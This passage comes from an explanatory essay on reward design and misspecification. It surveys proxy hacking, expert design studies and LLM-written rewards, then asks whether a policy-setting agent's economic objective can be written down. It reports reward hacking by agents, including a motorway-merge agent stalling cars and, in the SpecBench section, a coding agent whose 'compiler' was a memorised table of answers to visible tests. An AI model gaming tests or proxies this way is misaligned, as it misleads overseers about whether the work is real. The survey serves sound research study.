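where $\kappa$ is the degree of conflation, from just above 0 to 1. Their main theorem states that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the best policy under the proxy is the worst possible policy under the true reward if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. Their conditions for the trap give these thresholds:

| Terminal reward $M$ | Chance of leaving the common state $\epsilon$ | Best true reward per step | Conflation that traps the agent |
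|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 22% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.2% |

The best policy earns about the same reward per step in the last two rows. But when the reward is ten times larger and arrives about a tenth as often, the designer's margin for error is only a tenth as large.

Designers conflate reward and value deliberately when they reward progress to speed up learning. A program can also conflate them by accident when it learns the reward from people's choices. If people choose between two short clips partly by what they expect to happen next, but the program assumes they judged only what they saw, it can learn the value function and treat it as the reward. In the three-state environment, conflating the two traps the agent whenever $M$ is slightly above 1 and $\epsilon$ is small. Marklund and colleagues mention an agent that learned the video game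 Montezuma's Revenge from a reward of this kind. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

Potential-based shaping uses the same beliefs about value without causing this failure. If the designer uses $V_*$ as the potential, the agent gains about 97 points when it enters the instrumental goal from the common state and nothing for staying there, so it loses 1 point on each further step. The mistake is rewarding the agent for being in a promising state instead of for the change in value. But this form isn't foolproof either. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and others on a closely related reward that preserves the best policies when it is exact. In experiments where it was only approximate, it led agents to do poorly.

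### Whether an economy has this structure

Marklund and colleagues attribute the failure to two properties of the environment. The agent can't visit some high-reward states often, and some high-value states are easy to revisit but give far less reward than average. Their theorem covers only the three-state environment, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, so whether the result applies to an economy is a matter of judgement.

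Investment is an economic example of a means. It reduces consumption today and raises it later, and a government can encourage it every year, so it has the second property. But consumption lacks the first, because a prosperous country can consume a lot year after year. A standard growth model shows the effect of this difference. In the model, output is the cube root of the capital stock, a fixed share of capital wears out each year, and society saves a fixed share of output. Suppose the true reward is long-run consumption, and the proxy is consumption plus some weight times investment.

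| Weight on investment | Saving rate that maximises the proxy | Long-run consumption lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 29% |
| 0.67 or more | 100% | 100% |

Slightly confusing means with ends causes almost no loss here, and the loss grows gradually as the confusion increases. But the worst case is an ordinary one. With a weight of 1, the proxy is total output, and an agent that controlled the saving rate would invest everything and leave nothing to consume.

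Other goals fit the three-state environment better. A government that wants major inventions will get few of them however hard it tries, while firms can file minor patents every month at some expense. If a breakthrough is worth 100 points and arrives about once in 100 months, a reward of slightly more than 1 point a month for patents could make filing them the better strategy. Large one-off reforms could have the same structure if the agent is rewarded for preparatory steps that it can repeat. A rough reward is therefore probably accurate enough for some goals in an economy but not for others. A designer could identify many of the goals that need a more accurate reward in advance by checking which results are rare and which steps towards them can be repeated. If the rest of the reward is sound, an agent that pursues minor patents should mostly damage research policy, unless it diverts resources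 to them from elsewhere.

### Proxies that nobody can hack

One could avoid this kind of analysis with a proxy that is safe however far an agent optimises it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when such a proxy exists. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. An unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when the true reward doesn't, but it never scores the worse one higher.

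In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives more reward for a clean attic than for a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Ignoring differences in value between the rooms can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives more reward for the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, than for the kitchen alone.

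These proxies are safe only because the robot must either clean a room or leave it. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. The proxy that ignores the kitchen then ranks a 10% chance of cleaning the attic above certainly cleaning the kitchen, although the true reward ranks them the other way round. Skalse and colleagues proved that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the agent may choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards scores every policy the same.

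The proof relies on a policy's total reward being a sum over state-action pairs, with each pair's reward multiplied by how often the policy produces that pair. One can therefore picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and each reward function as an arrow pointing towards better policies. The policies fill a solid region, so if two arrows point in even slightly different directions, there is always a small step from one policy to another that increases the total under one reward function and decreases it under the other. This is also true among near-optimal policies, because they still fill a solid region.

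If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, like a government choosing between twenty complete tax codes, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward does exist. This requires a minor condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds to the original theorem. But the proof constructs the proxy from the true reward, so it doesn't help someone who can't write the true reward down.

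This theorem doesn't rule out people writing near-optimal rewards, because a hackable proxy can have zero regret. The robot whose proxy undervalues the kitchen will still clean all three rooms if it can, which is also the best result under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking.

The theorem does mean that a rising proxy score doesn't prove that true performance is improving. This matters for an economy, where a government would probably change its policy in stages and watch the indicators. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* finds that true performance often falls once an agent optimises an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point, and proposes a rule for stopping early. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a milder definition of hacking, in which an agent hacks a proxy only if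 it earns less true reward than an existing base policy. This would suit a finance minister, who already has a tax code and mainly needs to know whether the agent would do worse than it.

### How wide the target is

The best argument for optimism is that many reward functions produce the same good behaviour, and the designer needs only one of them. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a simple example in which an agent moves along a line and receives a reward of $c$ times its position. The agent should go right if $c$ is positive and left if $c$ is negative, so a small error in $c$ has no effect unless it changes the sign of $c$.

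The three-state environment also tolerates a wide range of rewards. With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the agent follows the best policy for any reward at the instrumental goal between −100 and 0.99, provided that the other two rewards are right. But the true reward of −1 is very close to the top of this range, so a designer can set the reward 90 points too low without harm, while setting it 2 points too high leads to the worst possible result. Someone who knows that a state is useful is more likely to set its reward too high than too low.

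How rare good reward functions are also depends on which alternatives one counts. In a large environment, a reward function chosen at random would almost certainly be useless. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that almost all reward functions are about halfway between ranking policies correctly and ranking them backwards. But designers don't choose at random, and a finance minister who rewards production and penalises inequality has already excluded most of the bad options. Choosing the weights is harder. In the growth model, changing them turned a negligible loss into a total one.

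Some errors in a reward function even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analysed policy gradient, a common training method that gradually makes high-scoring outputs more likely. It found that an agent can get stuck for a very long time on a mediocre output that it already produces often. A proxy reward that wrongly gives this output a low score can speed up learning by steering the agent away from it. For the same reason, rewarding partly correct answers could hold back a language model that was much more likely to give them than fully correct ones.

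Shang and colleagues also proved that errors about outputs the agent rarely produces at the start have a negligible effect on training. If this extended to economic policy, a designer whose agent began from existing policies could misjudge policies the agent was very unlikely to try at first without much affecting training. But the theory covers only single decisions by a simplified learner, and its guarantee requires the initial probability of the misjudged outputs to be exponentially smaller the longer training lasts. An agent that trains long enough to improve greatly on existing policy may therefore reach the policies that its designer misjudged.

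## Why a fixed environment does not make reward design easy

Researchers have found that people often design rewards badly even when they have a simulator and the environment is a fixed, perfectly known grid of sixteen squares. With a simulator, a designer can train the agent and see which policies it reaches instead of guessing. The lack of a simulator is therefore not the only obstacle to writing near-optimal rewards for an economy.

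### The trial-and-error loop

Designers with a simulator usually work by trial and error. They train an agent, watch how it behaves, and revise the reward until they are satisfied. In a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% had designed their most recent reward this way (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*).

The loop mainly makes up for poor foresight. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a grid much like the room with two units of dust. An agent trained there only on a proxy reward found two ways to game it. The researchers then added a penalty aimed at those exploits, and the retrained agent stopped gaming the reward and recovered much of the true performance.

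The loop helps less with the other three abilities. Watching an agent can remind a designer of a goal she forgot to include, but she still has to work out how to measure it. She also has to recognise bad behaviour when she sees it. Since she is revising the reward itself, she has to judge each agent by something else, such as a separate score or her own opinion.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) consider the loop appropriate in two situations. A designer may use it to tune extra rewards that exist only to speed up learning, or to revise the reward when an agent's behaviour changes her mind about what she wants. They object to changing the reward merely because one agent then performs better. The new reward may suit only that learning algorithm and training length, and they suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than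 the agents they used for tuning.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers. For eight of the publications, the researchers explained how they had designed the reward, and in every case they had used trial and error. They had started with a weighted sum of features, then adjusted the weights or the features until the car drove satisfactorily.

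In at least 13 of the 19 publications, the reward function rewarded ways of driving as well as results, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Potential-based shaping would have let the designers give hints without changing the best policy. Of the eight of these publications that the team examined closely, none separated the hints from the true reward or discussed any guarantee that the hints would leave the best policy unchanged.

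The team also compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate the total reward in both cases for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher total. A car that can arrive safely gets more reward by doing so, so these functions wouldn't necessarily train it to crash. But the error matters when the car has to weigh the risk of a crash against the reward for progress.

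One can measure how much risk a reward accepts by finding the chance of arriving safely, $p$, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrives}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crashes})$$

Suppose that arriving is worth 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. Then $p$ is 5/6, so the reward favours driving whenever the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 km. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would favour driving with 2,000 times as many crashes as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Real-world safety standards apply to all of the nine except one, which came from a racing game.

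Designers have a reason to set a low penalty for crashes. An agent that is learning to drive crashes constantly, and if the penalty is severe, it may learn never to move. But a penalty that stays low becomes too lenient once the agent drives well. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the agent improves.

The team saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in these rewards, perhaps because the designers had noticed and removed them while tuning by trial and error. If so, the designers fixed the faults that showed up in the cars' behaviour but missed others that a few lines of arithmetic could have revealed.

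### Thirty designers and four numbers

There is no agreed true reward for driving, so people can find obvious faults by reviewing published rewards but can't tell how often designers succeed. Booth and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people a task with a known true reward. They used a version of the hungry creature on its grid. The creature can't eat while it is thirsty, and it now has 200 steps to stay fed.

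The 30 participants came from four American research universities, and more than half were doctoral students. All of them had used reinforcement learning in research or passed an in-depth course that covered it. Each had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward made of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They had to train at least three agents, and the ten participants with the best final agents would each win $10. The first 12 participants struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid.

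Participants could have written a correct reward by copying the goal into it, giving 1 for each state in which the creature was not hungry and 0 for the others. Every available algorithm could learn from this reward. But 97% of participants added hints for the agent, and 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. The researchers tested each reward by computing an approximately optimal policy for it, so slow learning can't explain the failures.

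Some of the rewards failed because the environment varied. Food and water moved to new corners each time a participant trained an agent, and the reward had to work in all 12 arrangements. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards worked. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did. Participants may not have seen the hardest layouts during their hour, so the 53% failure rate probably overstates how often they would have failed with a single layout. But 17% of the rewards failed even in the easy layouts.

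The main cause was a misunderstanding of what an agent does with a reward. Most participants (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and chose numbers to match. One of them, working on the small grid, submitted this reward:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

This is sensible as a ranking, because a creature that isn't thirsty can go and eat. But agents add up rewards over time, and this creature can collect 0.3 on most steps by standing at the water and drinking. When the food is nine steps away, the creature has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it arrives. By a rough calculation, a creature that keeps setting out for the food loses nearly 0.1 points per step on average, while one that stays at the water gains nearly 0.2. The best policy under this reward is therefore to keep drinking and never eat. The participant's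 reward has the same flaw as the one in the three-state environment, where rewarding a useful step made the agent stay there.

Only 30% of participants said anything about rewards adding up or how often the agent would visit each state. One of them said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet this participant submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

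*Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces bad rewards to designers' wrong beliefs about the agent and their limited ability to work out consequences. Both problems were present here. A simulator should have helped with both, but participants tried only about four different rewards each. Failed runs were also hard to interpret, because a creature stuck at the water might have a bad reward or just need more training.

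### Rewards that suit one learner

Participants also tended to discard good rewards. Of those who tried several rewards, 22 submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts. Booth and colleagues used three standard algorithms to test every reward these 22 people had tried. For 15 of them, a rejected reward did much better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One participant rejected a reward that kept the creature fed for 138,092 of a million training steps and submitted one that, with the same algorithm, kept it fed for 1,031.

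These tests replaced each participant's algorithm and settings with standard ones, so some submitted rewards may have worked well in their original set-up. A reward that worked only there would still be a problem for anyone who wanted to reuse it. The researchers call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely.

They also tested 5,196 rewards without any participants. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the old and new rankings of the rewards was only 0.07. In a smaller test of 107 rewards and four algorithms, one reward scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. These scores count performance throughout training, so they partly measure how quickly an agent learns, and some of the low scorers might have caught up eventually. The plain true reward was the best of the 107 for two of the four algorithms.

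Sorg found that the best reward for a worm-eating agent depended on the learner, and these results suggest that this dependence is common. A government that replaced its tax-setting agent with a newer one would have to recheck the old reward.

### Checking a reward against a ranking

A designer can also check a reward without training an agent. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks some recorded runs from best to worst, a program ranks the same runs by their total reward, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

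$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. The result runs from −1, for exactly opposite rankings, to 1, for identical ones.

The driving reward from the earlier example gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A fourth option is to drive with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing. Its expected total is 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. It would be just as high if the one disagreement were trivial, because the coefficient counts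 every pair equally.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the hungry creature. A choice was correct if that reward trained better agents. When participants saw only the rewards, they chose correctly 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than chance. When they also saw each reward's coefficient, they chose correctly 93% of the time. This was a generous test, because the runs were ranked by the true reward rather than by a human expert.

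In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared pairs of video clips. Six participants saw the coefficient after every change, and five saw only the total reward for each clip. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny and results varied a lot within them. Tuning was also slow, with participants changing the weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

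None of these participants trained an agent between changes, which makes the method attractive when trials are expensive. But the method needs runs to rank, and to get a wide range of behaviour, the researchers recorded agents they had trained in simulation on different rewards. A check based on economic records would cover only policies that somebody had already tried.

### More capable agents

A designer may test a reward on a small agent and then use it for a larger one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens to an imperfect reward as agents improve. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulators, including one in which the agent sets policy during a COVID outbreak. They made agents more capable by enlarging their neural networks, training them for longer, giving them finer control over their actions or reducing the noise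 in what they observed.

With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In one simulator, the agent controlled some of the cars where a slip road joined a motorway. The true reward was for short journey times, and the proxy was for high average speed. A more capable agent learned to stop a car on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic moving fast but left the drivers behind that car waiting indefinitely.

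Four of the nine proxies produced sudden shifts, in which agents above some level of capability switched to a different strategy and their true reward dropped sharply. A designer who improved her agent in small steps could therefore see good results until the step that caused the drop. But greater capability did no such harm with four other proxies, so an imperfect reward doesn't always lead to worse results as agents improve.

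Marklund and colleagues propose limiting the agent's capabilities, which can work even when the proxy carries very little information about the true reward. They prove that a safe limit exists, but a designer would still have to find it. With a simulator, she could raise the agent's capability in stages and stop when the true reward began to fall, if she could measure it.

Later evidence from programming points partly the other way. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an entire operating system kernel. The agents received a written specification and visible tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the gap between the visible and hidden test scores.

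Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models had smaller gaps than weaker ones. These agents could read what the developer wanted, so a stronger model could use its extra ability to understand the request. The agents in Pan and colleagues' simulators had only a reward to learn from. The gap also counts honest failures, so a weak model that tries to make the features work together and fails gets the same score as one that never tried.

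Even the strongest models had some gap, and some of the hacking was blatant. One agent's supposed compiler was a 2,900-line table of memorised answers to the visible tests. Giving agents more attempts to improve their code did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. Explaining the aim in words may make a capable agent less likely to misuse an imperfect score, but it doesn't make the score safe to optimise.

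### Language models as reward designers

The best evidence that a simulator can make reward design manageable comes from systems in which a language model writes the reward. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, these systems typically produce far better rewards than people do.

Eureka, an influential example, gives a language model a description of the task and the environment's source code. The model writes a batch of reward functions, and Eureka trains an agent on each. It keeps the reward function whose agent scores best on the task, gives the model a record of how the value of each part of that function changed during training, and prompts it for improved versions. The button-pressing run described earlier was one round of Eureka.

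*A Bird's-Eye View* compares six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. All but one ran five rounds of eight rewards, so each of their searches trained 40 agents. REvolve, which keeps several groups of promising rewards and combines or alters them, did best overall, and the others performed about equally well. The paper also tests 30 design choices, such as giving the model tips on writing rewards, and only four clearly helped. It introduces two new methods that combine a few simple choices, and these took first and second place. The second-place method had no access to the task score during its search and relied on a model that judged images of each agent's behaviour.

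These systems don't seem to succeed by predicting which reward functions will work. One set of experiments included a check before training to reject any reward function that gave a random policy as much reward as an expert one. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates.

The searches also didn't gradually approach the reward that came with each benchmark. On the robot-arm tasks, the distance between each method's best reward and the benchmark's reward fell significantly from the first round to the last in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose significantly in ten. This distance had almost no correlation with how well the agents did. That supports the optimistic point that many different rewards can produce the same good behaviour, but it also means that a designer can't judge a reward by how closely it resembles an established one.

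Language models still greatly reduce the number of trials. The search for the hungry creature's reward went through thousands of candidates, while these systems went through 40 candidates to find good rewards for robots. But each search needs a way to tell which agent did best. Eureka uses the task's own score, so someone must already have defined success.

That score's weak match with human ratings on care and humanoid tasks suggests it can be unreliable. But there were only two raters, both co-authors of the paper, and they rated 257 clips. The 95% interval for the correlation on care tasks runs from 0 to 0.76, so the strength of that match is very uncertain.

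The result is clearer for the highest-scoring humanoids. Nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed. A designer who only wanted the robot to cross the room might not mind. Across all the tasks, the two raters also agreed less about naturalness (0.54) than about whether the robot had done its task (0.83), but 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoids were the lowest possible.

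A model that watches the robot can replace the score, but it rates strong policies less accurately than weak ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings of high-scoring policies differed from the task score by about 0.42 on average, nearly double its error on weaker policies. The human raters' error stayed near 0.23 for both. A model like this can help a designer turn a bad reward into a decent one, but it is least reliable at telling a good policy from a near-optimal one.

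### Larger environments

All of these environments are tiny compared with an economy. The best evidence on size comes from Zhao and colleagues' programming tasks, where larger programs tended to have larger gaps between the visible and hidden tests. The worst gap was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines, meaning that an agent passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, because some large programs divide neatly into separate parts.

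Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gap grows because the number of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of tests of individual features. A reward for an economy could have the same weakness. A designer might choose sensible terms for production, inequality and public debt one at a time and still miss what an agent could do by trading one against another. This is only an analogy, since the coding agents were trying to pass tests and were not trained on a reward for an economy. But Booth's participants had trouble with interactions among just four numbers.

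Designers on a serious project would probably do better than the people studied, who had little time and many of whom were students. A company or government could employ a large team for months, use language models to propose rewards, and check each one against expert rankings. No study here tested such a team. Booth and colleagues' experiment would also be hard to repeat for an economy, because it relied on having a true reward to mark the answers against.

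The language-model experiments also suggest that writing a good reward may be easier than identifying it. In one test, Eureka had 16 attempts at writing a reward for each of ten robot-arm tasks. On seven of the tasks, writing all 16 at once, with no feedback, worked about as well as revising them over several rounds. The first batch often contained a good reward, but Eureka identified it only by training an agent on each one. A team designing a reward for an economy might also have a good one among its first drafts but, without a simulator, be unable to tell which it was.

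## Writing down an objective for an economy

People need to decide what counts as good before they can tell which draft reward function is good. Suppose a finance minister has a perfect forecaster who can predict every effect of any policy, including how people would respond to it. She wouldn't need a simulator, but she would still have to decide what she wants and express it in measurable quantities.

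### Indicators and indexes

The simplest objective is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services a country produces. Statisticians publish it every quarter as a single number, so it would be easy to use as a reward. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, credits growth with helping to pay for health systems and schools. But it also quotes Simon Kuznets, who helped develop national income accounting and warned that a nation's welfare "can scarcely be inferred" from its income. GDP includes the timber from a felled forest but doesn't subtract the loss of the forest, and it doesn't measure who receives the income.

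The group proposes 31 indicators to publish alongside GDP, including household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness and fine particles in city air. Nearly half come from the UN's existing development goals, so most countries could start straight away. But several indicators appear two to four years late, and many countries don't regularly run the surveys that other indicators require. The group also found no comprehensive measure of how one country's policies affect the rest of the world. Designers of AI systems have a similar problem. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that they often optimise shallow measures of value because they have nothing better.

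A list of indicators isn't yet a reward function, because it doesn't settle whether a country is better off when, for example, the air gets cleaner but loneliness rises. An index settles this by putting the indicators on a common scale and taking their weighted sum. The group's 14 experts recommended developing a few such headline figures but, after long deliberation, could not agree on even one. Commentators on their report were also divided. Bizikova and Adhikari describe some who think only a single index could compete with GDP and others who think a single figure would defeat the purpose.

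Someone has to choose the weights. A statistical method can derive them from how the indicators vary together, but that variation has no bearing on how much each indicator matters. The Human Development Index, a well-known UN alternative to GDP, weights its dimensions equally, a choice the group calls "essentially arbitrary". Experts or the public can choose the weights, but the result depends on who takes part and how the organisers frame the question. Researchers can also use people's choices or surveys of life satisfaction to estimate the trade-offs people make in their own lives. The group found usable estimates for life expectancy but not for some of the other things it wanted to include.

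Even an objective that combines only income and equality leaves a lot to decide. One option the group considered was to adjust average income for inequality, using any of several standard measures. Suppose a country has two households and three possible tax policies:

| Policy | Household incomes | Total income | Average income, adjusted by the Gini index | Average income, adjusted by the Atkinson index |
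|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low tax | 20 and 100 | 120 | 40.0 | 44.7 |
| Medium tax | 35 and 75 | 110 | 45.0 | 51.2 |
| High tax | 45 and 50 | 95 | 46.3 | 47.4 |

Each adjustment multiplies average income by one minus the inequality index. The low tax gives the highest total income, the medium tax scores highest with the Atkinson adjustment, and the high tax scores highest with the Gini adjustment. Economists routinely use both indexes, and a minister who chose one for technical reasons might not realise that the choice also determines which tax scores highest.

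The Atkinson index has a parameter for how much its user dislikes inequality. The table uses a value of 1, but the medium tax is best for any value between about 0.44 and 2.1. So she doesn't need to know precisely how much she dislikes inequality, at least when choosing among only three policies.

### From individual well-being to a social objective

A social welfare function starts from people instead of indicators. It takes each person's well-being under a policy, $u_i$, and returns one number for the whole society. A utilitarian function adds everyone's well-being together, while a function based on the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle considers only the worst-off person:

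$$W_{\text{utilitarian}} = \sum_i u_i \qquad\qquad W_{\text{Rawls}} = \min_i u_i$$

If well-being is the logarithm of income, so that a 10% rise is worth the same to rich and poor, the medium tax scores highest under the utilitarian function. The high tax scores highest under the Rawlsian function, because the poorer household then has 45.

Both functions need numbers for well-being that one can compare between people. Could a government avoid this by using only people's rankings of the policies, which it can learn by asking them? Suppose three voters rank the taxes as follows:

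1. low, medium, high
2. medium, high, low
3. high, low, medium

Two of the three prefer low to medium, two prefer medium to high, and two prefer high to low. No reward function can represent these majority preferences, because they form a cycle. If low gets a higher reward than medium, and medium a higher reward than high, then low must also get a higher reward than high.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes far beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a social ranking:

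- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the social ranking.
- No single person's strict preferences always prevail.
- The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

If there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

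Arrow's theorem rules out a general procedure, but it doesn't show that a particular country has no good objective. A minister who wrote down her own ranking of policies would have a consistent objective. She would be what Arrow called a dictator, but regret is defined only by what the designer values, so she could still write a near-optimal reward, although she couldn't present it as a neutral summary of what the public wants.

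Majority voting also works in some common situations. Suppose an odd number of voters each have a favourite tax rate and like other rates less the further those rates are from it. Majority voting then ranks the rates consistently, with the median voter's favourite first. The third voter above breaks this pattern by preferring both extremes to the middle.

The other way out is to use more information than rankings. Amartya Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person feels is not enough. Suppose a landlord rates the low tax 3 and the high tax 1, while a nurse rates them 0 and 1. If we add the ratings, the low tax wins 3 to 2. Multiplying the nurse's ratings by 3 doesn't change her preferences, but the high tax then wins 4 to 3. We can't learn the right unit for comparing their ratings from either person's choices.

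Once somebody supplies such a unit, social welfare functions become possible again. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information of this kind the most promising way to escape Arrow's result. But this information permits both the utilitarian and the Rawlsian function, so the minister still has to choose between the medium and the high tax. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, conclude that any coherent social welfare function requires collective judgements about which values to pursue, and that some people's values will inevitably lose out.

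Arrow's theorem might also apply to a single person who weighs several indicators, since three indicators can rank three policies in a circle just as three voters can. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that it doesn't apply to moral criteria, because a criterion can rank given options in only one way, so a rule for combining criteria doesn't have to work for every possible combination of rankings. In practice, the minister's indicators are numbers and she can add them up, but first she has to decide how many points of cleaner air offset a point of loneliness, which is the same kind of decision as choosing a unit for the landlord and the nurse.

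### The central bank loss function

Central banks have come closer than most institutions to writing an objective down. Economists often describe a bank's aims with a loss function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed:

$$L = (\pi - \pi^*)^2 + \lambda x^2$$

Here $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^*$ is the target. The output gap $x$ is the percentage difference between what the economy produces and its potential output, the amount it would produce if prices adjusted freely. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much output matters relative to inflation. Svensson (2003) argues in *The Inflation Forecast and the Loss Function* that central banks should publish this formula with a number for $\lambda$.

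Suppose the bank must choose between two outcomes:

| | Inflation gap | Output gap | Loss if λ = 1 | Loss if λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 2 | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 |
| Outcome B | 1 | 2.5 | 7.25 | 2.56 |

A is better when $\lambda$ is 1, and B is better when it is 0.25. The two are equally good when $\lambda$ is about 0.57.

Svensson suggests that each member of the bank's committee work out their own $\lambda$ by ranking a few sample outcomes. For example, a member who prefers A to B must have a $\lambda$ above 0.57. The committee then adopts the median. This avoids Arrow's problem if each member likes a value of $\lambda$ less the further it is from their own. A committee that had to set many weights at once would have no single scale on which to find a median.

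Economists can also derive $\lambda$ from a model of the economy by choosing the value that maximizes the modelled population's welfare. A column on such research, carried by Naked Capitalism (2018), describes a weight of about 0.25 as considerably higher than academics had usually considered. Debortoli, Kim and colleagues find in *Designing a Simple Loss Function for Central Banks* that the weight on economic activity should be high, and sometimes higher than the weight on inflation. The disputed values of $\lambda$ therefore cover the range in which the choice between A and B reverses.

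Part of their explanation is that stabilising economic activity also stabilises other things that affect welfare but are not in the formula. So the best $\lambda$ depends on how the economy works as well as on how much people care about output. The formula is a fitted proxy, like the last reward for the dust-collecting robot. A committee member who ranks sample outcomes by their two gaps alone could therefore choose the wrong $\lambda$.

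How accurate does $\lambda$ need to be? Suppose higher energy prices would push inflation 3 points above target, and the bank can remove one point of inflation for each percentage point by which it pushes output below potential. If the true $\lambda$ is 1, using other values has these costs:

| λ the bank uses | Inflation gap | Output gap | True loss | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 4.50 | 0% |
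| 2 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 5.00 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 5.00 | 11% |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | −2.4 | 6.12 | 36% |
| 0 | 0.0 | −3.0 | 9.00 | 100% |

In this simple case, getting the weight on output wrong by a factor of two raises the loss by only 11%, while ignoring output doubles it. A committee with a rough idea of its priorities could therefore do fairly well.

Which outcome the formula favours can also depend on whether it squares the gaps. Svensson defends squaring because it makes a deviation more urgent the larger it is. The economist Charles Goodhart preferred to add up the sizes of the gaps without squaring them. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, squaring favours outcome A and Goodhart's version favours B. Goodhart also doubted that a committee could agree on a formula, since the coefficients would be somewhat arbitrary, the members change, and their views shift with circumstances. An unelected committee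 choosing its own objective might also look undemocratic. Svensson replies that the committee would only be interpreting the government's instructions, and that the government could object once the formula was public.

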